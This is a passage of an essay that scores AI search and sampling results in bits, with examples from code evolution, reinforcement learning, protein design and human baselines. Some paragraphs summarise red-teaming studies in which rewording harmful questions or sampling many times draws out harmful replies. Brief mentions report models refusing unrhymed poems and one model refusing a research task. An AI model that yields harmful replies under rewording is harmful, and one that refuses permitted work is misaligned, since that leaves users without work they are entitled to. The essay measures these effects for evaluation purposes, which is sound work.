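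The ratings, the style reference and the prompt change which images the model is likely to produce, so the total uses more than one model prior. If the reference is the personalized model with Branwen's prompt and style, only the last three rows count, and they come to about 23 bits.

*Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* also points out that a better image model would make many of these 23 bits unnecessary, since Branwen used some of them to reject malformed or incoherent images. The essay counts mangled hands as a waste of 0.25 bits, which is what it takes to reject about one image in six. If the next version of the model draws hands correctly, a person who gets the same picture from it will have contributed fewer bits.

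### Prompt, temperature and checkpoint

The wording of the prompt can change the score by more than the search does. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model rephrase harmful questions and estimated how often five safety-trained models would give a harmful reply. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was 1 in 5,000. The highest estimate among 25 rewordings was 45 percent. A harmful reply is therefore worth 12.3 bits with the original wording and 1.2 bits with that rewording. On another question, rewording raised the estimate for Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand, a difference of 28 bits, although the smaller figure is too low to check by ordinary sampling.

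A person can lower the score to zero by putting the answer into the prompt. Someone who tries a hundred prompts before finding one that works has also searched, even if the last prompt succeeds on the first attempt. The reference distribution should therefore use the prompt a person would have used without the search, such as the original statement of the task.

The sampling temperature T, which controls how random the output is, also changes the number of bits. Software raises the probability of each candidate token to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the model has two candidate tokens and the correct one has a probability of 1 percent at temperature 1. Producing it then counts as 6.6 bits. At temperature 0.5 its probability falls to about 1 in 9,800, or 13.3 bits, and at temperature 2 it rises to about 9 percent, or 3.5 bits.

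At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so it gives the same output every time. Every target region then has a probability of 0 or 1, and a result scores either infinitely many bits or none. Angell and colleagues found that at temperature 0 Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful questions. When they drew 10,000 samples per question at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of them. For most of these questions, a harmful reply therefore scores infinitely many bits at temperature 0 but a finite and often modest number at temperature 1.

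More elaborate sampling can have as large an effect as further training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes an algorithm that favors whole texts that already have a high probability under a pretrained model. It needs no additional training or outside signal of which answers are correct, yet its single-attempt performance on reasoning tasks about matches that of a model trained with reinforcement learning. But the algorithm uses extra computing time to propose and reject changes to each answer, which one could reasonably count as search rather than as part of the reference distribution.

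The last choice is the checkpoint, the saved version of the model at a particular stage of training. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text and then usually train it further, often by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a small model, run at temperature 0, got wrong before reinforcement learning but right afterward. In 64 attempts at each problem, the pretrained checkpoint solved all 29 at least once, and on average 23.5 percent of its answers were correct. At that average rate, a correct answer is worth about 2.1 bits under the pretrained checkpoint. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that the pretrained model's distribution already contains all the reasoning paths of the trained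 version. However, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports a modest real gain in reasoning from longer training.

Further training can lower the bits for some problems and raise them for others. In an experiment with Qwen3-14B, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share solved at least once in 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. The training made frequent answers more frequent and some rare correct answers rarer. If the pretrained checkpoint solves a problem once in 30 attempts and the trained one solves it once in 1,000, a correct answer counts for about 5 bits when the pretrained checkpoint is the reference and about 10 when the trained one is.

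In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Branwen describes how training on human preferences makes outputs less diverse, so much so that some models refuse to write poems that don't rhyme. An unrhymed poem may therefore score many more bits under an assistant trained this way than under the pretrained model it was built from.

A better model generally lowers the number of bits credited to search for the same result. If last year's model writes a satisfactory report once in 1,000 attempts and this year's writes one once in 8, the same report counts as about 10 bits of search under the first model and 3 under the second. Comparing searches from different years by their bits therefore requires using the same checkpoint for all of them. Otherwise, newer searches will look weaker just because the model improved.

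### Estimating the probability

A single run of the model gives the probability of one exact text, but the target region usually contains many texts. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 divides its probability among "USA", "United States" and other correct wordings. It gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "U.S. of A." a lower one because that wording is unusual.

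*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this effect by subtracting the probability of the listed wording from the total for that wording and all its synonyms. If the listed wording has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and all correct wordings together have 1 in 4, the surprisal is about 10 bits but the optimization power is 2 bits. Models that reason before they answer also require summing over every chain of reasoning that ends in an acceptable answer.

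Nobody can list all the acceptable versions of an essay or a computer program, so the usual solution is to draw samples and have a person, a test program or another model judge each one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the share of samples that show a given behavior the query's "elicitation probability". They point out that the probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute to calculate but may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions in any wording.

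The precision of such an estimate depends on the number of successes. A relative error of 10 percent requires about 100 successes, and so 100/p samples. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, that is 10¹¹ samples. Scores in bits need less precision, because an error of 10 percent in p shifts the score by only 0.14 bits. A few successes are enough to estimate the score to within about a bit. Even if 10,000 samples contain no successes, p is below 3 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, so the result scores at least 11.7 bits.

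For rarer results, researchers use importance sampling. They draw outputs from an altered model that succeeds more often, and weight each success by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average of these weights, with failures counting as zero, estimates p. Angell and colleagues alter a model by shifting its activations, and can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples.

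In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead train a copy of the model to produce the event more often while penalizing it for drifting too far from the original. They tested this on events as rare as one in a billion (30 bits), mostly the appearance of a particular token in a short output. For events between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95 percent of the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within 1.2 orders of magnitude (4 bits) on average.

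Importance sampling can fail when the altered model concentrates on a few ways of succeeding and neglects others. Most estimates of p are then too low, so search gets too much credit. Two other methods avoid altering the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but keep shifting sampling effort toward unfinished texts that seem likely to succeed. The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes successive edits to a complete text and accepts or rejects each one. When Yang and colleagues tested this second method on events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it never produced the event. An estimate of zero would mean infinitely many bits, so such a failure gives no information about the true score.

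*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a random input makes a small model, run at temperature 0, output a given token next. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both did better than plain sampling. These methods would have to be adapted to score an answer to a fixed prompt, because the randomness is then in the output rather than the input.

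Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling requires finding examples of success, which is sometimes impossible. They imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate if one treats the hash as random. An extrapolation method could, in principle, estimate the probability of a result that no search has yet found.

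Jones and colleagues forecast how far the best of many prompts will raise the probability. They measure the elicitation probability p of each of a few hundred prompts and extrapolate from the largest values to a much bigger set. In their model, log(1/p) for the most effective prompt falls as a power of the number of prompts. If the best of 100 prompts left 20 bits to search and the best of 1,000 left 16, the model would predict 12.8 bits for 10,000. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten (3.3 bits) of the true probability. The forecasts are based on the ten highest values in the test set, so an unusual set can distort them.

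### The optimization that the model prior hides

The main objection to this reference distribution is that it does not count the optimization done in training. A model that has memorized a difficult proof produces it on the first attempt, so the proof scores close to zero bits. The model prior already includes the work of finding the proof.

Developers can deliberately move bits from search into training. Beirami and colleagues mention that Llama 2, a language model from Meta, learned from outputs that best-of-n had selected. If a model learns to imitate the best of 64 samples perfectly, a single output from the new model has the same distribution as the best of 64 from the old one, so users get equally good answers either way. That distribution's KL divergence is still up to 4.58 bits from the old model but zero from the new one. The objection therefore rules out using the current model's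 prior to measure the total optimization that went into an answer. It doesn't apply when deciding whether to pay for more search, because the buyer already has the trained model.

Scoring the answer against an earlier checkpoint counts what the model learned after that checkpoint, which scoring against the current one leaves out. For the 29 mathematics problems, scoring against the pretrained checkpoint shows that reinforcement learning added roughly 2 bits per correct answer, but it still leaves out everything the model learned in pretraining. Before pretraining, a model has random parameters and gives all tokens roughly equal probabilities, so using that version as the reference is approximately the same as using the uniform distribution over sequences of tokens.

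## Experiments comparing search with plain sampling

Repeated sampling from the same model is the natural control for a search that uses a language model. Several research groups have run this comparison, giving the search and the sampler the same budget. If only one of N independent samples is at least as good as the search's result, the result scores about log₂ N bits under the model prior, and fewer if several samples are that good. If none is that good, the result scores at least log₂(N/3) bits with 95 percent confidence.

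### Evolving programs

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for computer programs by evolution. A language model writes candidate programs, an evaluator runs and scores them, and the model edits some of the best. AlphaEvolve has set several mathematical records. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

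Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested how much of this success depends on evolution. They took nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and allowed each method $20 per problem. AlphaEvolve is not public, so they ran ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, once on each problem. The simplest alternative, which sampled independent programs from the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. A second alternative showed the model a few programs from the previous batch, chosen at random from those that had run without errors, regardless of score. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems.

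The experiment's results can also be converted to bits. The researchers drew 2,000 independent programs per problem, some of them beyond the $20 limit, and calculated how likely a smaller sample was to contain a match. If m of n programs match ShinkaEvolve's result, the chance that k of them include a match is 1 − C(n − m, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The score is about log₂(n/m) bits, so a single match in 2,000 gives 11 bits, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.5 to 16.

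*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses a larger sample of 25,600 programs from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It compares this plain sampling with its new method, TTT-Discover, which uses the same number of samples but keeps training the model during the search. One task was a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping sets, where a smaller bound is better. Plain sampling reached 0.380906, which beats AlphaEvolve's 0.380924, and TTT-Discover reached 0.380876. The open-source evolutionary system OpenEvolve did worse than plain sampling, at 0.380965, but its long prompts caused many of its answers to be cut off.

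On another task, writing fast code for graphics chips, search won by a wide margin. TTT-Discover's program took 1,161 microseconds on an Nvidia H100 chip. The best of the 25,600 samples took 5,390, and the best human entry in a public competition took 1,371. The table converts these comparisons to bits, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reference for the first two rows and gpt-oss-120b for the rest:

| Result | Samples | At least as good | Score |
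|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve, four problems | 2,000 each | one or more | about 11 bits or fewer |
| ShinkaEvolve, other five problems | 2,000 each | none | at least 9.4 bits |
| AlphaEvolve, Erdős problem | 25,600 | one or more | about 14.6 bits or fewer |
| TTT-Discover, Erdős problem | 25,600 | none | at least 13.1 bits |
| TTT-Discover, H100 program | 25,600 | none | at least 13.1 bits |

In the mathematical tasks, many of the sampled programs run their own numerical optimization, for up to five minutes in the first experiment and ten in the second. This optimization is part of the reference distribution here, so it is credited with no bits.

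The way people set up a problem can also improve every method's result. For an inequality about functions and their Fourier transforms, AlphaEvolve and all three methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound about twenty times as much as search had, but it didn't add to any method's lead over another because all three used it.

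### What counts as an equal budget

Many comparisons allow evolution and independent sampling the same number of programs, but evolution uses more tokens per program because its prompts contain earlier programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks, using GPT-5 mini. Each program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens under evolution and 4,000 to 6,000 under independent sampling, an average ratio of 5.7. Drawing 5.7 times as many samples makes finding a rare result up to 5.7 times as likely, so counting programs instead of tokens can overstate evolution's advantage by up to 2.5 bits.

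When both used the same number of tokens, evolution's best score was at most 5 percent higher than sampling's in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task, and slightly lower in one of those 12. Evolution led by 23 to 28 percent in the other three, all of which involved the Heilbronn problem. The goal in that problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

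These percentages compare scores rather than probabilities, so they do not convert directly into bits. The sampling results still allow a rough estimate, because each doubling of the sample adds one bit. The last doubling raised sampling's best Heilbronn score by 1.37 percent. At that rate, closing a gap of 23 to 28 percent would take another 15 to 18 doublings. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, the last doubling raised the best score by 3.63 percent. At that rate, closing a gap of 5 percent would take one or two more doublings.

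When packing 26 circles of any size into a square, evolution led by only 1 to 4 percent, but the last doubling of the sample brought no measurable improvement. This small lead could therefore be worth more bits than the large lead on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues conclude that a fresh sample is almost as good as evolution on the four tasks other than Heilbronn, which is true when comparing scores but may be false when comparing bits.

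A better prompt can reduce the number of samples needed. None of the 2,000 programs that Gideoni and colleagues sampled reached ShinkaEvolve's circle packing. In an earlier test, they had added a function to the prompt that calculates the largest possible radii, and 1,000 samples were enough to reach the packing. With that prompt, the packing scores about 10 bits or fewer.

The evaluator can also inflate search's lead over sampling. On a task of scheduling database transactions, one evolutionary method initially scored five times as high as sampling. Its winning program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, a rare outcome that was in the evaluator's target region but not in the user's. Once Oved and colleagues required programs to schedule every transaction, the lead fell to 2 percent.

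The size of evolution's advantage also depends on the model. On Cloudcast, evolution led by at most 5 percent with GPT-5 mini and by 53 to 59 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Where evolution clearly wins

An earlier experiment strongly favored evolution. In *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had language models write rules for tasks such as packing bins and planning routes. Their simplest evolutionary loop shows the model the best rule so far, asks for a new one and keeps it if it is better. With 500 queries to GPT-3.5, this loop did better on average than plain sampling from GPT-3.5 with as many as 100,000 queries. A factor of 200 in queries corresponds to 7.6 bits. But this figure may overstate evolution's advantage, because the comparison used the average of a top fraction of the samples, and someone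 who samples would keep only the best one.

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, used nearly the same loop but requested many edits of the best program in each round. They compared it with ordinary repeated sampling, which generated the same number of answers but always edited the original program. On circle packing, only versions of the loop reached the top scores. The best run slightly beat AlphaEvolve's original record after 14 rounds of 512 answers, or about 7,200 answers. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets, the methods did not differ significantly.

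Evolution can also beat prompting alone on small budgets. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) applies it to programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, with 64 proposals per run. Evolution kept improving throughout the run, while prompting alone gained little after the first few draws. *CodeEvolve* (2025) tests an open-source system on packing 32 circles. The full evolutionary method beat AlphaEvolve's score, but a simplified version and one without evolution did not.

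Evolution has an advantage when a good program is a useful starting point for a better one. The search can then reach a 20-bit result through improvements of only a few bits each, as with selecting a story paragraph by paragraph.

### Reinforcement learning and the pretrained model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compares pretrained models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The versions with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given one attempt, but the pretrained models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher at 128 attempts.

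To see how this can happen, suppose the pretrained model solves each of two problems in 5 percent of attempts. Training raises the rate to 90 percent on one problem and lowers it to 0.1 percent on the other. The average success rate on the first attempt rises from 5 to 45 percent. With 128 attempts, the pretrained model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model has only a 12 percent chance of solving the second.

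The researchers drew up to 2,048 samples per problem on the hardest questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A correct answer that appears once in 2,048 samples scores 11 bits under the pretrained model, so training can add at most 11 bits by making that answer certain. They also note that even random tokens would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. Saying that the pretrained model "already contains" a solution therefore means little unless we also state how many attempts it takes to find it.

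The sampling settings also affect the number of bits. At each step, the researchers discarded the least likely tokens, which together held up to 5 percent of the probability. A solution that needs one of these tokens scores infinitely many bits, as it would at temperature 0, even if its score under the model's full distribution is modest.

Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognize the correct answer. A person who receives 128 answers from the pretrained model and cannot check them needs up to 7 bits of information to pick out the correct one. A trained model that usually succeeds on the first attempt saves the person this work, even if it solves no new problems.

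One objection is that pretrained models may reach correct answers by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, equivalent to about 10 bits. With 1,024 independent guesses, the chance of at least one correct answer is 64 percent. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. The pretrained model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such grade-school problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the pretrained model had valid reasoning for five of six problems, excluding an ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six.

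Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied in 2025 with a stricter version of pass@k, which counts an attempt only if the answer is correct and another language model judges the reasoning to be correct too. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The two sets of results may be compatible, because the hand checks covered only a few problems and tested whether a model produced any valid solution, not how often it did.

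Another reply was that the training runs had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They reported that it solved some tasks the starting model failed no matter how many times it tried. Such failures set only a minimum on the number of bits a correct answer scores. After 256 failures in a row, the minimum is 6.4 bits, but the true score could be 7 or 70.

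The evidence from 2026 is still divided. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found a modest gain from longer training, while *What Broke & Why* found that training reduced the number of problems solved within 64 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that training can take a model beyond its pretrained version if the problems follow a curriculum. The gain in these experiments is at most about 11 bits on problems that the pretrained model sometimes solves. No one has measured the gain on problems it never solved.

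### Random proteins and designed proteins

Biologists use the term "functional information" for optimization power under a uniform reference distribution. Jack Szostak introduced the idea, and Robert Hazen and colleagues developed it in 2007. Functional information is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of all possible configurations that perform a function at least as well as a chosen threshold. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* gives the example of an enzyme, whose degree of function could be how much it speeds up a reaction. Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer (2022), in *Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning*, apply the same formula to the target region of any search algorithm.

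Laboratories can sample from this distribution on a large scale. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Szostak searched about 6 × 10¹² proteins, each containing a stretch of 80 random amino acids, for ones that bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They estimated that about 1 in 10¹¹ random proteins does so, which gives ATP binding 36.5 bits of functional information. With 20 kinds of amino acid, one exact sequence of 80 amino acids has a surprisal of 346 bits. ATP binding has far fewer bits because an estimated 10⁹³ different sequences bind ATP.

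Generative models now design proteins that bind to a chosen target. *SeedProteo* (ByteDance, 2025) reports laboratory hit rates of 70 to 80 percent on two therapeutic targets. A successful design therefore scores only 0.3 to 0.5 bits when the reference is the process that produced the tested designs.

The 36.5-bit and 0.5-bit figures describe different targets, so the 36-bit difference between them can't be credited to the model. A random protein may be much more or much less likely to bind ATP, a small molecule, than a particular therapeutic target. The required binding strength also matters, because a stricter threshold leaves the same or a smaller fraction of random proteins, and some of SeedProteo's designs bind extremely tightly, at picomolar concentrations. A valid subtraction would require screening random proteins of the same length against the same target at the same threshold.

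The hit rate may also include selection before the laboratory test. Designers commonly generate many candidates and test only the most promising. If software chose the best 1 percent, the reference distribution would already include up to 6.6 bits of selection.

Two models can be compared directly if they are tested on the same tasks. *ProtDBench* (2026) uses ten protein targets of varying difficulty and gives every method the same binding sites and permitted lengths. *From Surfaces to Volumes* (2026) compares the existing model BoltzGen with a version that also learned from a second model of protein shape. On the same design tasks, 14.95 percent of the original model's candidates passed computational checks, compared with 19.90 percent of the new version's. A passing design therefore scores 2.7 bits under the original model and 2.3 under the new one, an improvement of 0.4 bits. The comparison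 included no laboratory tests, so this figure applies to passing the software's checks, not to binding.

### The gain at a stated budget

A result's score under the model prior differs from a search's gain over sampling with the same compute. Suppose one sample in 8,000 is good enough, so the result scores 13 bits. Sampling 1,000 programs then succeeds 12 percent of the time. If a search succeeds in half of its runs with the same compute, it is about four times as likely to succeed, a gain of 2.1 bits. Sampling 40,000 programs succeeds more than 99 percent of the time, so no search with that much compute can gain more than about 0.01 bits over it, although the result still scores 13 bits.

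The ranking of the searches can also change with the budget. In *Evolution or Illusion*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on Cloudcast. EvoX ranked last by the average single run but first by the best of 40 runs. Such an experiment therefore measures how much one method gains over another on a given task, with a given model and budget, but not the total optimization behind the answer.

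## What a competent human would have produced

Yudkowsky observes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that people often judge an AI's answer by whether a competent person would have thought of it. If someone can find a solution without apparent effort, it seems likely to turn up anyway, so people give it little credit, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would almost never find it. They presume a base level of intelligence and measure improbability from there instead of from random noise. Yudkowsky gave this as one reason many people in 2008 thought that AI had made no progress. The programs of the time produced worse solutions than the ones people considered obvious, so the programs seemed stupid rather than slightly intelligent.

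A *human reference distribution* is the distribution of what a stated population of people would produce with stated time and tools. If a quarter of professional copywriters would write a slogan at least as good as the AI's, the slogan scores 2 bits. A uniform distribution over strings could easily give the same slogan 300 bits. The copywriters' schooling, practice and discarded drafts add no bits because they are already part of the reference, much as the model prior leaves out the work done in training. A score near zero therefore means that people in the stated population can do the task, though it may still be hard.

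### Which people, how long and with what help

Researchers disagree about which people to use as the reference group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) warns that comparisons often draw on a narrow group, and estimates what share of the world population would answer each test question correctly. Its scale is logarithmic, so it converts directly into bits. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses a similar scale, with the rule of thumb that each higher level makes a correct answer ten times rarer, which adds about 3.3 bits.

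The choice of reference population can affect the score more than the AI's work does. Suppose one adult in 10,000 is a specialist, a quarter of specialists could solve a problem in a week, and nobody else could. A correct solution scores 2 bits if the reference population is specialists and 15.3 bits if it is all adults.

The probability is an average over people, so it can hide large differences between them. A correct solution scores 6.6 bits if every specialist solves the problem in 1 percent of attempts, and also if 1 percent of specialists solve it every time and the rest never do. But one specialist making a hundred attempts will probably solve it in the first case and almost certainly fail in the second.

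The time allowed has a similar effect. If a specialist has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an answer in a day and a 1 in 4 chance in a month, the same answer is worth about 10 bits when the reference is a day of the specialist's work and 2 bits when it is a month.

The tools people may use also affect how much credit the AI gets, especially if those tools include AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses human results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The participants had a fixed 8 hours and could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. Help from an older AI leaves less credit for a newer one. If people may consult the AI under study, they can hand in its answer. If the AI does equally well in half of its runs, that answer scores at most about 1 bit.

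*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, has developers describe how they recruited the people who took the human test, how much time they gave them, and how the test differed from the AI's.

### AlphaGo's move 37

Compared with a uniform reference, a human reference usually lowers the number of bits because people favor good answers, but it raises the number when people avoid the answer in question. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, in a match of the board game Go. AlphaGo played move 37 of the second game, and Google later reported that, according to its data, a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it, which is 13.3 bits. Go players place stones on the 361 points of a grid. With 36 stones already played, about 325 points were open, and a uniform choice among them gives only 8.3 bits.

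Both figures are surprisals of move 37 alone, but optimization power depends on the probability of playing any move at least as good. If no other move was as good, the human figure stays at 13.3 bits. Suppose instead that five moves, including move 37, tied for best, and that people play one of the five 30 percent of the time. Move 37 then scores 1.7 bits against human players and 6.0 against a uniform choice, so the human reference now gives the lower figure.

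Deciding between these cases requires a ranking of moves that doesn't come from AlphaGo. AlphaGo plays the move its search has tried most often, so its own ranking would put almost every move it plays first. A stronger Go program could rate all the open points. One would then add up the probabilities that a human would play each move rated at least as highly as move 37.

The 1 in 10,000 figure came from a neural network trained to imitate human players, because no collection of games contains the same position often enough to count what people do there. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier version of AlphaGo, whose network learned from about 28 million positions in games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on an online server. On a million other positions, it predicted the human's move 57 percent of the time.

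Such accuracy mostly reflects ordinary moves. To test the estimates for rare moves, one could collect all the moves that the network gave about a 1 in 10,000 chance and count how often people played them. That would check the estimates on average but could not confirm the estimate for a single position.

"A human" in this estimate therefore means something like a strong online player. Google also put the probability of Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which he won, at 1 in 10,000. A network trained only on Lee's games might have given that move a much higher probability.

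AlphaGo's search starts from such a network's probabilities, so move 37's surprisal under the program's own prior is also roughly 13.3 bits. The search adds a bonus to each move's estimated value, which is proportional to the network's probability for that move and shrinks each time the search tries it. A move that people hardly ever play starts with almost no bonus, so it needs a very high estimated value for the search to choose it. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) argues that AlphaGo must have learned move 37's value by playing against itself, since the rest of its evaluation came from human games.

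### How many bits a sample of people can support

For most tasks, the direct way to estimate a human reference distribution is to have people do the task. Suppose an AI beats all N people in a random sample. If its result were another draw from the human distribution, each of the N + 1 results would be equally likely to be the best, and the AI would come first with probability 1/(N + 1). Beating everyone therefore suggests about log₂(N + 1) bits, although the true score could be much higher.

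The 95 percent lower bound of log₂(N/3) bits for samples from a language model also applies to people, but it is too low when N is small. The exact bound is −log₂(1 − 0.05^(1/N)), which comes from solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 for p, the share of people who could match the AI.

People are also expensive to sample. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, spent an average of $9,123 on each expert's attempt at a research task, including salary and computing. The table applies that price to samples of different sizes:

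| People beaten | Suggested score | 95 percent lower bound | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 bits | 0.7 bits | $27,000 |
| 24 | 4.6 bits | 3.1 bits | $219,000 |
| 100 | 6.7 bits | 5.1 bits | $912,000 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 8.4 bits | $9.1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits | 18.3 bits | $9.1 billion |

A million drafts from a language model, at one cent each, would cost $10,000. Even testing everyone alive could give a finite score of at most 33 bits, which is the score if exactly one of 8 billion people could match the AI.

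One way to get past the limit is to fit a curve to human results and extend it. Suppose that chess ratings in some population average 1,500, with a standard deviation of 350, and that a program has a rating of 3,600, far above any person's. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, about one person in a billion would reach 3,600, which is 30 bits. A logistic distribution with the same average and standard deviation has a heavier tail and gives about one in 53,000, or 16 bits. The two curves are similar in the middle, where most of the players are, and there are no human results near 3,600 to show which fits better there.Raising the normal curve's standard deviation to 400 also lowers its estimate from 30 bits to 24.

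Adding up bits across tasks as if they were independent can also give a larger total. An AI that beats three different people on each of eight tasks gets about 2 bits per task, or 16 in all. That total measures how rarely eight separately chosen people, one per task, would all do so well. But someone who is good at one task is probably good at the others too. If one expert in 200 could match the AI on all eight tasks, its results would come to only 7.6 bits relative to individual experts.

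Yudkowsky's remark on obvious solutions includes another case in which the bits don't add. A person who sees how to write one program that solves many problems will find all the solutions together no more impressive than the program. Deep Blue's programmers had to build the chess computer only once, although it had to work out its moves afresh in every game. If the people in the reference population are allowed to write programs, they need the right idea only once, so a thousand won games may score hardly more bits than the program.

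### Twenty-four experts and eight tasks

Jaffe and Sherburn built eight AI research tasks to measure how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. The tasks covered topics such as choosing training data and modeling human preferences. The 24 experts they recruited had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand and then had 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. The median expert worked for 67 hours.

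The experts and models had the same computing budget. Both only described their experiments, and the same AI agent wrote and ran the code. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so this reference distribution describes specialists who had AI help with coding but not with the research itself.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The 24 expert attempts were spread over eight tasks, an average of three per task, and some tasks may have had only two. The model therefore shouldn't be credited with the 4.6 bits that the table lists for 24 people. Beating the best of three people suggests 2 bits for that task, with a lower bound of 0.7.

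The published efficiency figure is an average, in which a large lead on one task can make up for a deficit on another, so it doesn't show that the model beat every expert on every task. If the model had, we could pool the attempts and say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 12 percent of experts, averaged over the attempts, could match it, which gives the 3.1 bits in the table. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the tasks, so at most 22 of the experts' attempts are available for comparison.

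The efficiency ratio does not convert into bits either. The base-2 logarithm of 2.3 is 1.2, but that equals the number of bits only if doubling an expert's computing doubles the chance of reaching a given score. This is nearly true for someone drawing independent samples to find a rare result. But an expert learns from each experiment, so a second 20 hours may add much more or much less to that chance than the first. Finding out would take many attempts at each budget.

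Several other choices in the experiment affect how strong the human reference is:

- Using the best expert on each task sets a higher standard than using a typical one. If a result is rare, three experts are about three times as likely as one to match it, which lowers the score by 1.6 bits.
- Equal computing does not mean equal cost. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, so the price of one expert attempt would buy 32 attempts by the model. Keeping the best of 32 would add up to 5 bits relative to a single attempt by the model, but the gain relative to the experts depends on how much the model's scores vary.
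- The experts were new to the setup. Automatic checks rejected 5.6 experiment descriptions per attempt by the best experts, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, mostly because the descriptions left out details. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69 percent between the first and last 10 hours of computing. Practice might have made them a little stronger, although rejected descriptions used up no computing time.

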